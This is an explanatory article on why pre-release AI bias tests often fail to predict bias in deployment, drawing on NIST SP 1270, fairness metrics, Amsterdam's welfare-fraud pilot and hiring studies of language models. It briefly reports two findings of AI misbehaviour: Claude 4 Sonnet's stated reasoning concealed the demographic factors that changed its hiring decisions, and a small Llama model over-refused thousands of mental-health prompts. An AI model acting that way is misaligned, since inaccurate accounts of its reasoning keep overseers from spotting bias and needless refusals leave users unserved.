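# Why bias tests run before release may not predict how an AI system behaves in use

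## What a bias test before release measures, and what NIST said it may miss

A bias test measures whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. Developers commonly run one before release, but a system can pass it and still treat groups unequally once people use it. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards, published it as Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270).

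A disparity is a difference in how a system treats groups, on a stated metric. The gap is the difference between the bias that a test measures before release and the bias that appears in use. A test before release can measure disparity but not the gap, because the system is not yet in use. The City of Amsterdam, for example, wrote in a public register of algorithms that its model for screening welfare applications treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a live pilot in 2023 in which most of the disparities found in the original model ran the other way.

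### Task, data and groups

Before a bias test can be run, someone has to define what the system decides, about whom, and which outcome counts as correct. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues how these choices shape the result. For example, a pretrial tool predicts whether an arrested person will commit a new crime or miss a court date. Researchers usually reduce the judge's options to release or detention, which leaves out text-message reminders, childcare and help with transport to court. A fairness formula can then show that the tool spreads detention evenly across groups, but not that detention was an acceptable option.

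Schwartz and colleagues argue that calling a model biased is not meaningful without information about the specific task. This is a problem for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whose makers cannot foresee every use. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, therefore decline to prescribe fair outcomes for such systems. They ask the companies that supply models to disclose whom they serve, and the organisations that deploy the models to run evaluations closer to real use.

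In the meantime, developers test on stand-in tasks. Anthropic reports results on political even-handedness and on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions that probe for stereotypes. OpenAI includes a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in its system card for GPT-5.6. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, object that the dominant benchmarks grade a model's words, while AI agents now screen job applicants, recommend credit decisions and triage patients. A model could give even-handed answers and still treat people unequally when it acts as an agent. It is unsettled whether current models do this. Morla and colleagues tried four models, and a measure of the size of the disparity and a randomisation test gave conflicting results.

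The tester also needs cases with known outcomes, normally ones that the developers kept out of training, and these may be quite unlike the people the system will be used on. Amsterdam drew its training data from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports, while the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The glossary in SP 1270 uses the term "evaluation bias" for tests whose population does not represent the users or whose metrics do not suit how people will use the system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that arrest, or the decision to apply for a loan, has already filtered the population, so a test on even a perfect sample of those people cannot reveal unfairness in how they came to be arrested or to apply.

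The tester then divides the cases into groups. US law names protected characteristics for employment, credit and housing; elsewhere the tester must judge which characteristics to use. Testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite lawsuits by Black women that failed because the women could not prove sex discrimination when white women were unaffected, or race discrimination when Black men were unaffected. Group averages are least useful for disability. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a hiring system may unlawfully screen out one disabled applicant even if disabled people as a broad group score well.

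### The confusion matrix and four metrics

After the system decides the test cases, the tester sorts the results for each group into a confusion matrix, a table of four counts. True positives (TP) are people the system correctly flagged, and false positives (FP) are people it wrongly flagged. True negatives (TN) are people it correctly did not flag, and false negatives (FN) are people it should have flagged but did not. A fairness metric turns these counts into a figure that the tester can compare across groups.

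In an invented example, a system assesses two groups of 1,000 people, each with 200 people it should flag. It flags 160 of those 200 in each group. It also wrongly flags 80 people in group A and 120 in group B, which leaves 720 true negatives in A and 680 in B.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP+FP)/total | Of the whole group, the share the system flags | 240/1,000 = 24% | 280/1,000 = 28% |
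| False positive rate | FP/(FP+TN) | Of the people it should leave alone, the share it flags | 80/800 = 10% | 120/800 = 15% |
| False positive share | FP/total | Of the whole group, the share it wrongly flags | 80/1,000 = 8% | 120/1,000 = 12% |
| False discovery rate | FP/(TP+FP) | Of the people it flags, the share it flags wrongly | 80/240 = 33% | 120/280 = 43% |

Group B does worse on every line, but the gaps differ in size. Its false positive rate is one and a half times group A's, while the share of its members flagged is only a sixth higher. The system catches 80% of the people it should flag in both groups, so a tester who looked only at that measure would report no disparity.

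The metrics can also point in opposite directions. The denominators are the reason: as *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) sets out, the false positive rate is a fraction of people sorted by their true condition, and the false discovery rate a fraction of people sorted by the system's prediction. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted condition is true, links the two. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the share of the right people whom the system catches:

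False discovery rate = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p]

Suppose now that the system should flag 400 people in group B instead of 200, and that it has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. Group B then has 320 true positives and 60 false positives. The false discovery rate is 33% in group A and 16% in group B, and the system flags 24% of group A and 38% of group B. When base rates differ, a useful system with equal TPRs and FPRs will have unequal false discovery rates unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Schwartz and colleagues cite the general result that some fairness conditions cannot all be met at once except in highly constrained cases.

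Amsterdam's first model had this problem. Lighthouse Reports found false positive rates of 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, and false positive shares of 18% and 14%. The false discovery rate was instead higher for Dutch applicants, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch ones. These figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated and that groups should bear that burden evenly.

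Others would reject similar metrics outright. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues that equality of false positive rates, though intuitively appealing, does not track anything about fairness. So passing a bias test always means passing on one metric, which somebody chose for reasons that others dispute.

### The threshold and the limit

Many systems produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it triggers action. Amsterdam, for example, sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Lowering the threshold flags more people correctly but also more people wrongly, and these increases may differ between groups. A bias test result obtained at one threshold therefore may not hold at another.

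Finally, testers have to choose how large a disparity to accept. Schwartz and colleagues quote the "four-fifths" rule from US hiring guidelines, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the first version of the invented example, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, which is the result for 76% of group A and 72% of group B. The ratio of those rates is 0.95, so the system passes comfortably. It would fail if testers applied the same threshold to the false positive rates, because A's rate is two-thirds of B's.

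Courts also consider statistical significance, meaning whether chance could explain the disparity. If the two groups' underlying false positive rates were equal, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between 10% and 15% in about one in 400 such tests. With the same percentages but groups a tenth of the size, it would do so in about one in three. A system can therefore pass a small test simply because the test included too few people. According to research cited in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026), group-by-group evaluations routinely stall over how much data is enough to act on, as well as over which metric and groups to use.

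### SP 1270 and its three categories of bias

NIST took up AI bias in response to a 2019 executive order on AI standards, and held a workshop on bias in 2020. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), the draft guidance that followed, drew on a survey of 313 articles, books, reports and news items. Reva Schwartz told NIST's news service at the time that developers often build a tool for one purpose and people then use it in very different contexts. NIST published the final version on 15 March 2022. In the announcement, Schwartz described the main change as a new emphasis on the social context in which people use AI. The guidance is voluntary. It is based on literature, expert advice and public comments, so it gives reasons to expect a gap between test results and behavior in use, but no estimate of how often one occurs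 or how large it is.

Schwartz and colleagues sort bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups, and people can produce it without conscious prejudice by following existing rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic error, for instance when a sample does not represent the population or when an algorithm meets data unlike those it learned from. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to make judgments and fill in missing information, and being aware of it is not enough to control it.

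A confusion matrix helps measure statistical bias. Systemic bias can be in the records used as the "correct" answers, in which case outputs that repeat the bias count as correct. Much human bias enters only when a caseworker or doctor reads the output and decides what to do, and a test of the model alone doesn't cover that step.

### Why testing falls short

NIST uses the term test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) for the checks people make on an AI system throughout its life. Schwartz and colleagues list several ways these checks go wrong. Developers often lack the ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which to judge an output, or have noisy labels. They rely instead on measurable proxies, such as using arrests to measure crime. They test under optimal conditions, or conditions far from those of use, so the resulting metrics are hard to generalise. If they tweak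 many candidate models enough, one may look highly accurate on a standard dataset by luck. Some organisations use deployment as the test, in some contexts without institutional review.

SP 1270 says that developers build AI systems for specific real-world settings but often test them in "idealized scenarios". The 2021 draft by Schwartz and colleagues described tests in "near-laboratory conditions", after which the tool goes "off-road". The final text adds a warning that without monitoring it can be difficult to know whether real-world performance matches the laboratory measurements, or whether newly collected data still resemble the training data.

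*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds cases from education, healthcare and other fields in which systems did well on standard benchmarks but failed to produce the intended results in use. Some overall scores hid differences between groups. These cases show that the pattern is widespread, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs.

NIST has no finished testing standard, and its proposed TEVV standard was still a draft outline in August 2026. That month the agency also published the first public draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own assessments of real-world impact.

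### The lifecycle, and why findings go back to the start

The 2021 draft divided an AI system's life into three stages. In the final version, Schwartz and colleagues added a fourth, test and evaluation, which runs alongside the other three.

In pre-design, an organisation frames the problem, identifies data and decides whether the problem needs AI at all. Bias at this stage can come from who makes those decisions, whose views they leave out, and institutional biases in the available datasets. During design and development, the team identifies likely sources of bias, plans how to reduce them and checks the effect as training proceeds. Before release, it must thoroughly assess whether the system stays within limits it set beforehand, and record the sources of bias, the remedies and the results. In deployment, the organisation monitors the system, reassesses it, and retrains or withdraws it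 if necessary. If a deployer retrains the model on new data for its own setting, it should work with the model's producer to measure bias again.

When testing in deployment shows that a system departs from its goals, the team should return to pre-design and reconsider the data and the formulation of the problem. Schwartz and colleagues cite the practice of predicting people's need for care from their past medical costs, which severely underestimates need among groups with poor access to care, such as African Americans. Adjusting the threshold would be quicker than a redesign, but it wouldn't fix this error, which lies in the choice of what to predict. Any redesign then needs its own tests, since new data and new requirements can bring new bias.

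### What must hold for a result to carry over

The results of a bias test hold only if the population and the use stay as they were in the test. If either changes, bias can emerge that the test could not detect. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for fair models, makes this point formally. Its fairness guarantee applies only to the contexts that were assessed, and beyond them fairness, like accuracy, "is an extrapolation".

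For a test before release to predict how a system behaves in use, the system must also not change the data used to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that standard evaluations treat each person's outcome as independent of everyone else's and all decisions as made at once, though real decisions are made in sequence. If a bank refuses a loan to one member of a family, another member may become less able to repay theirs. People who learn how a system selects may also change their behaviour.

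Finally, the labels have to be correct. The invented example assumes that we know how many people the system should flag, but a real tester takes that number from records of arrests, investigations or repaid loans. Suppose the records were wrong about 40 of the 120 people in group B who seemed to be wrongly flagged, and the system was right to flag those 40. Group B's false positive rate would then be 80 out of 760, or 10.5%, against 10% in group A. Errors in the labels would account for nearly all of the disparity that the test reported. Errors in the other direction could just as easily hide a real disparity.

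## How a change of population, use or prompt changes the bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, used the term "emergent bias" for bias that appears only in use, when the context differs from the one the system was designed for. One of their examples is a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read. SP 1270 also uses a narrower term, "deployment bias", for bias that arises when people use a system in ways its developers did not intend.

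SP 1270 describes a tool meant for prescreening homeless people that agencies used for the assessment itself. An assessment may correct mistakes made in prescreening, but when the tool is used for the assessment, there is no later step to correct its mistakes.

Bias can also emerge without any misuse. SP 1270 describes an advert for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that reached at least 20% more men than women. Women cost more to reach, so an algorithm optimised for cheap views showed the advert to more men. Checking the advert's wording would not have revealed the disparity, because it came from advertising prices.

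### The arithmetic of a new population

The false positive share, which is the metric Amsterdam chose, depends on the base rate as well as on the model:

False positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

A system can produce false positives only among people it should not flag, and the base rate determines how many such people there are. In this invented example, a developer tests a model on two groups and then releases it into a population where the base rate is 7% in both groups.

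| | Base rate | False positive rate | False positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, group A | 60% | 30% | 0.40 × 30% = 12% |
| Test, group B | 40% | 20% | 0.60 × 20% = 12% |
| Use, group A | 7% | 30% | 0.93 × 30% = 27.9% |
| Use, group B | 7% | 20% | 0.93 × 20% = 18.6% |

In the test, the model wrongly flags 120 of every 1,000 people in each group, and the developer reports no disparity. In use, it wrongly flags 279 per 1,000 in group A and 186 per 1,000 in group B, though the model and its threshold have not changed.

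Comparing false positive rates would have shown the disparity from the start. The shares were equal only because group A had fewer people who could be wrongly flagged. A different change of population would have favoured group A. With base rates of 80% in A and 40% in B, the shares would be 6% and 12%.

The example also optimistically assumes that the false positive rates stay the same. Each rate is an average over many kinds of people, and a new population may include more of the kinds that the model gets wrong.

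### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. Suspicious cases were far more common in this training data than among the city's beneficiaries, and the 7% whom caseworkers flagged were only suspected of problems. A city adviser's figures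 show that more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing.

The city first ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

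The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applicants labelled "investigation worthy", they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among the other applicants. This weakened the link in the data between the "investigation worthy" label and a non-Western nationality, or anything correlated with that nationality.

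The correction appeared to work. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and men were still at a disadvantage. The disparity in false discovery rates grew, as did the disparity between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against women with a migration background.

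The city used the reweighted model on live applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July, according to the city's own *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The pilot's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, though he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured.

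The finding that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged doesn't by itself show whether the disparity was real or due to chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to Pulitzer Center, but neither published account gives the number of women and men or a test of statistical significance. The 22% figure would fit if the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, or 30% of men and 36.6% of women. If half the applicants were women, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the first about one time in six, and one at least as large as the second about one time in 200.

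Data protection law also prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

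The cause of the reversal is even harder to establish. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the disparities changed direction. The invented example above shows that equal false positive shares can become unequal when base rates change, but it is not evidence that this happened in Amsterdam. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 in other ways, the employees who checked the flags may have judged them differently, or the reversal may have been due to chance.

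Men were at a disadvantage in the tests of the reweighted model, but women were when the city put it into use. Whatever the reason, the earlier result would have misled anyone who relied on it.

### Short tests and longer writing

For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the context of use also includes the prompt, which differs from one user to the next. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they need to know whether results from short, simple prompts hold for others.

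Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared a short test of gender bias about occupations with longer writing tasks. The short test, adapted from the BIG-bench suite of benchmarks, gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measures the probability that the next word is male, such as "he", or female, such as "she". They used 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male. They then had models write three kinds of longer text about people in the same jobs: bedtime stories, passages for learners of English, and user personas, which are sketches of imaginary customers that product designers use. For each text, they recorded whether the pronouns were mainly male or female.

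They compared the short test with the longer texts on three metrics. Let m be the probability of a male result for an occupation and f the probability of a female one. Skew is the average of m − f over all occupations, which measures a general lean towards one gender. Neutrality is the average of |m − f|, which measures the size of the difference regardless of direction. A model that made every mechanic a man and every nurse a woman could have a perfect skew score of zero and the worst possible neutrality score. The stereotype metric is the average probability of a result that matches the occupation's majority gender, minus the average probability of one that does not.

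Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. They could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so they compared the short and long tests on the other seven models. Across the three metrics and three kinds of writing, the rank correlations between short and long tests ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12. The model that looked least biased on the short test was never the least biased in the longer writing. Results for different kinds of writing also correlated only weakly with each other, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

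With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Picking models at random would also miss the least biased one in all nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. The results therefore support Lum and colleagues' conclusion that there is not yet evidence to justify using the short benchmarks as a stand-in for bias in real use. They do not show that the benchmarks are worthless. The longer tasks are closer to real use, but the researchers still wrote the prompts themselves.

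### From scores to decisions

Bias can also arise when an organisation uses a model's scores to fill a limited number of places. Suppose a model gives four candidates from group A scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2, and four from group B scores of 5 each. Both groups average 5, so a test that compares averages would show no disparity. But an employer who interviews the three highest scorers would see only candidates from group A.

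Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common bias metrics predict unfair outcomes in selection decisions. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama 3 (70 billion). In one task, the models screened résumés for four jobs, with names that signalled gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. In the other, they graded English essays by first-language speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers then simulated many rounds of selection in which only the highest-scoring candidates were chosen.

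The table gives the correlation between each metric and the actual difference in selection rates. Earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure how far apart two groups' score distributions are. The rank-biserial correlation pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the model scores the first group's candidate higher, minus the share in which it scores the second group's candidate higher.

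| Metric | Résumé screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The common metrics worked well on essays but failed on résumés. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the scores were distributed differently. Essay grades were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while résumé scores were lopsided with extreme outliers, so averages were a poor guide to who scored highest. When the researchers compared models to choose one for résumé screening, the common metrics often ranked more biased models as fairer.

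The rank-biserial correlation has a built-in advantage here because it compares candidates the same way the simulated selection does. This is also what makes it useful, since a tester who knows how an employer will use the scores can choose a metric to match. But a supplier who sells one model to many employers may not know whether they will interview one applicant in two or one in fifty. And because the study simulated the selections, it cannot show how a recruiter who sees the scores would act on them.

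### Hiring prompts with company details

Small additions to a prompt can also change the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With nothing else added to the prompt, these instructions kept racial differences in interview rates to about two percentage points or less in all four open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B).

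The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the difference for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The largest differences averaged about 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 with a single instruction.

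Wherever a disparity appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Disparities of similar size remained when the researchers left out the language about diversity on Meta's careers page.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial disparity disappear, but the disparity returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its stated reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases, so reading it would not have helped an employer notice the bias.

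Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model instead of the prompt. They compared a model's internal activity on texts about different groups, found the direction in which it differed, and shifted the activity to the midpoint between the groups. This brought the disparities in the open-weight models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot do this, because it has no access to the model's internals.

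Other evidence suggests that context matters less. Knowledge at Wharton, in an article partly written by AI, describes a study in which 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than White men with identical qualifications, often by just a few percentage points. The differences persisted when the researchers changed the district in the scenario from diverse to mostly White, reworded the prompts, or left out interview transcripts. Both studies found bias in the same direction, but they changed different things, and a result that holds in a new district may not hold when a company description or a limit on places is added.

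Newer models may also behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial difference went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and then to no detectable difference in 2026. The figures from 2025 may therefore not describe current models. The 2026 result does not refute Karvonen and Marks, though, because their models also looked fair until someone added details to the prompt. When a supplier replaces the model behind a product, earlier bias tests no longer describe what the employer is using.

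### How far realistic testing helps

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tried to make bias tests more like real use. They used twelve datasets covering nine applications, including medical decisions, recruitment, education and translation, and changed details such as gender or nationality while keeping the rest of each case the same. They weighted each application by how much harm bias does there, with three for severe harm, two for moderate and one for mild. These weights are a value judgment, and the researchers invite users to change them.

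One study tested Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and three small Llama models, and found that fairness in one application did not reliably predict fairness in another. On a fairness scale where 1 is best, o4-mini scored 0.76 on one set of medical questions and GPT-4.1 scored 0.36. On film recommendations the order reversed, and o4-mini scored 0.39 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.77. By these scores, o4-mini would be the fairer choice for a hospital and GPT-4.1 for a streaming service, so if both relied on a single general score, one of them would choose the less fair model for its purpose.

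Tests built around an application can also expose failures that a quiz about stereotypes would miss. In a mental health task, one small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts, and words such as "minor" and "teenager" could trigger a refusal. An organisation using the model to find people in distress would have served some groups worse, even if the model never produced a biased sentence.

Realistic tests can predict bias in use much better if the tester knows the task, the wording of the prompts and how people will use the answers. Karvonen and Marks found the effect of company details because they thought to add them. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not cover every application, language or demographic group, and they call for continued monitoring as uses change. Testing every combination is not feasible, because each new prompt, employer and group multiplies the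 number of cases.

Tests cannot include some changes because nobody has thought of them or they have not happened yet. The makers of the homelessness tool could have tested it as a full assessment only if they had foreseen that agencies would use it that way. Amsterdam's early trial was realistic by most standards, with real applications and experts who reinvestigated the flagged cases, but it could not include the people who would apply in the summer of 2023.

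## How a system's own decisions distort the data used to judge it

Testing a system on its real users would avoid any mismatch in population, prompts or setting, but the tester would still need to know which of its decisions were right. This ground truth is often missing.

An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Other outcomes are known only later. A lender that checks five-year loans after one year counts everyone who has not yet defaulted as a good borrower, so a group whose members tend to default later looks safer than it is.

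Testers often have to use a proxy for the outcome. Schwartz and colleagues describe hiring systems that estimate "employment suitability" from measures such as time spent in a previous job. That measure may count against people who lost jobs because they had no reliable transport.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for need, the practice that SP 1270 criticises. US health systems and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile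 and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147, and care for White patients $4,995. But it did not look fair when judged by health, because Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

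A developer who tested the algorithm only on how well it predicted costs would therefore have passed it. The researchers found the disparity because they also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Even these records may understate the disparity, since doctors can record illnesses only in the people they see.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

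*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents consensus recommendations that dataset documentation explain who chose the labels, how the labels were produced and where proxies were used. This would alert a tester to the use of cost as a proxy for health, but the tester would still need a second source of information about health to measure the resulting error.

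### A lender that sees only its own borrowers

Selective labels are outcomes that people can observe only after certain decisions. For example, a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. As D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system therefore come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

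In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 360 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 200 | 600 |
| Good applicants turned away, if no rejected applicant would have repaid | 0/720 = 0% | 0/360 = 0% |
| Good applicants turned away, if every rejected applicant would have repaid | 200/920 = 21.7% | 600/960 = 62.5% |

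In both groups, 90% of borrowers repaid, so comparing repayment rates shows no disparity. If being flagged means being refused, the share of good applicants turned away is a false positive rate. The lender cannot calculate it because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It approves 800 in group A and 400 in group B, and 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay. If half the rejected applicants in each group would also have repaid, the lender turned away 12% of the applicants in A who would have repaid and 45% of those in B. But if 180 of the 200 rejected in A would have repaid, and only 60 of the 600 rejected in B, the figures are 20% and 14%, and A fared worse. Both possibilities fit the lender's records, which don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Assuming that rejected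 applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones would hardly help, because the highest possible figures would fall only from 22% to 20% in A and from 63% to 60% in B.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The lender could approve a random sample of the people its model would reject. Suppose it lends to one in ten of them, 20 people in group A and 60 in group B, and half of each sample repay. It can then estimate, with 95% confidence, that its model rejects between 7% and 17% of good applicants in A and between 38% and 51% in B. The ranges no longer overlap, so the lender can conclude that its model rejects a larger share of good applicants in B.

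The lender has to accept 40 defaults to learn this. In other settings, the burden falls on people who did not choose to take part. A court that released defendants at random would risk new crimes, and a welfare office that investigated at random would demand bank statements from people nobody suspects.

In fraud detection or medical diagnosis, experts can re-examine a sample of cases the system did not flag. Amsterdam's experts reinvestigated applications the model had flagged, which can reveal wrongful flags but not missed cases. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* suggests closer analysis of a subset of records, or a planned experiment, because observational data alone cannot show whether groups really differ or are just labelled differently.

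Having experts examine unflagged people is expensive, though, and the experts may share the biases of whoever made the original labels. It also requires large samples when the condition is rare. If 2% of unflagged people in one group have the condition and 3% in the other, experts would have to examine nearly 4,000 unflagged people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When several people have been making the decisions, a tester can use differences in their leniency to evaluate a model. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues propose a method for this called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. The tester has the model choose the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compares the remaining 70, whose outcomes are known, with the strict judge's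 70. If fewer of the model's 70 missed court, the model chose better at the same rate of release.

The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, for example because the court assigns them at random. The tester also learns nothing from it about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train models as well as evaluate them, and analyses how much can be learned from those differences. But once a single model with one threshold replaces the judges, new decisions no longer contain these differences.

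A standard correction for missing outcomes is to give more weight to known cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such corrections often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are known, even if the records include everything the decision-makers knew. If every loan officer rejects a certain kind of applicant, there are no known outcomes for similar applicants to weight more heavily.

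### Retraining on the approved

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data it is later trained or judged on. A lender creates one when it retrains its model only on data from the applicants it approved.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which there are two types of applicant and everyone would repay. The model starts with a slight preference for the type that makes up 10% of the population, so the lender approves only those applicants, and all of them repay. Retraining on their records strengthens the preference to the maximum the example allows, and the other 90% never get a loan. According to the lender's records, every approval was correct. Retraining on complete records would have removed the preference in one step.

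A lender can correct wrongful approvals more easily than wrongful refusals. If it approves too many people, some of them default and it can tighten its rules, but it can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Even when records are complete, people may change their behaviour in response to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues build on an earlier result that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how much the population changes when the model does, β how sharply the training objective responds to changes in the data, and γ how strongly the objective curves around its best solution. The effects of weak reactions therefore fade with repeated retraining. A stable model may still be unfair, because stability means only that further retraining would not change it.

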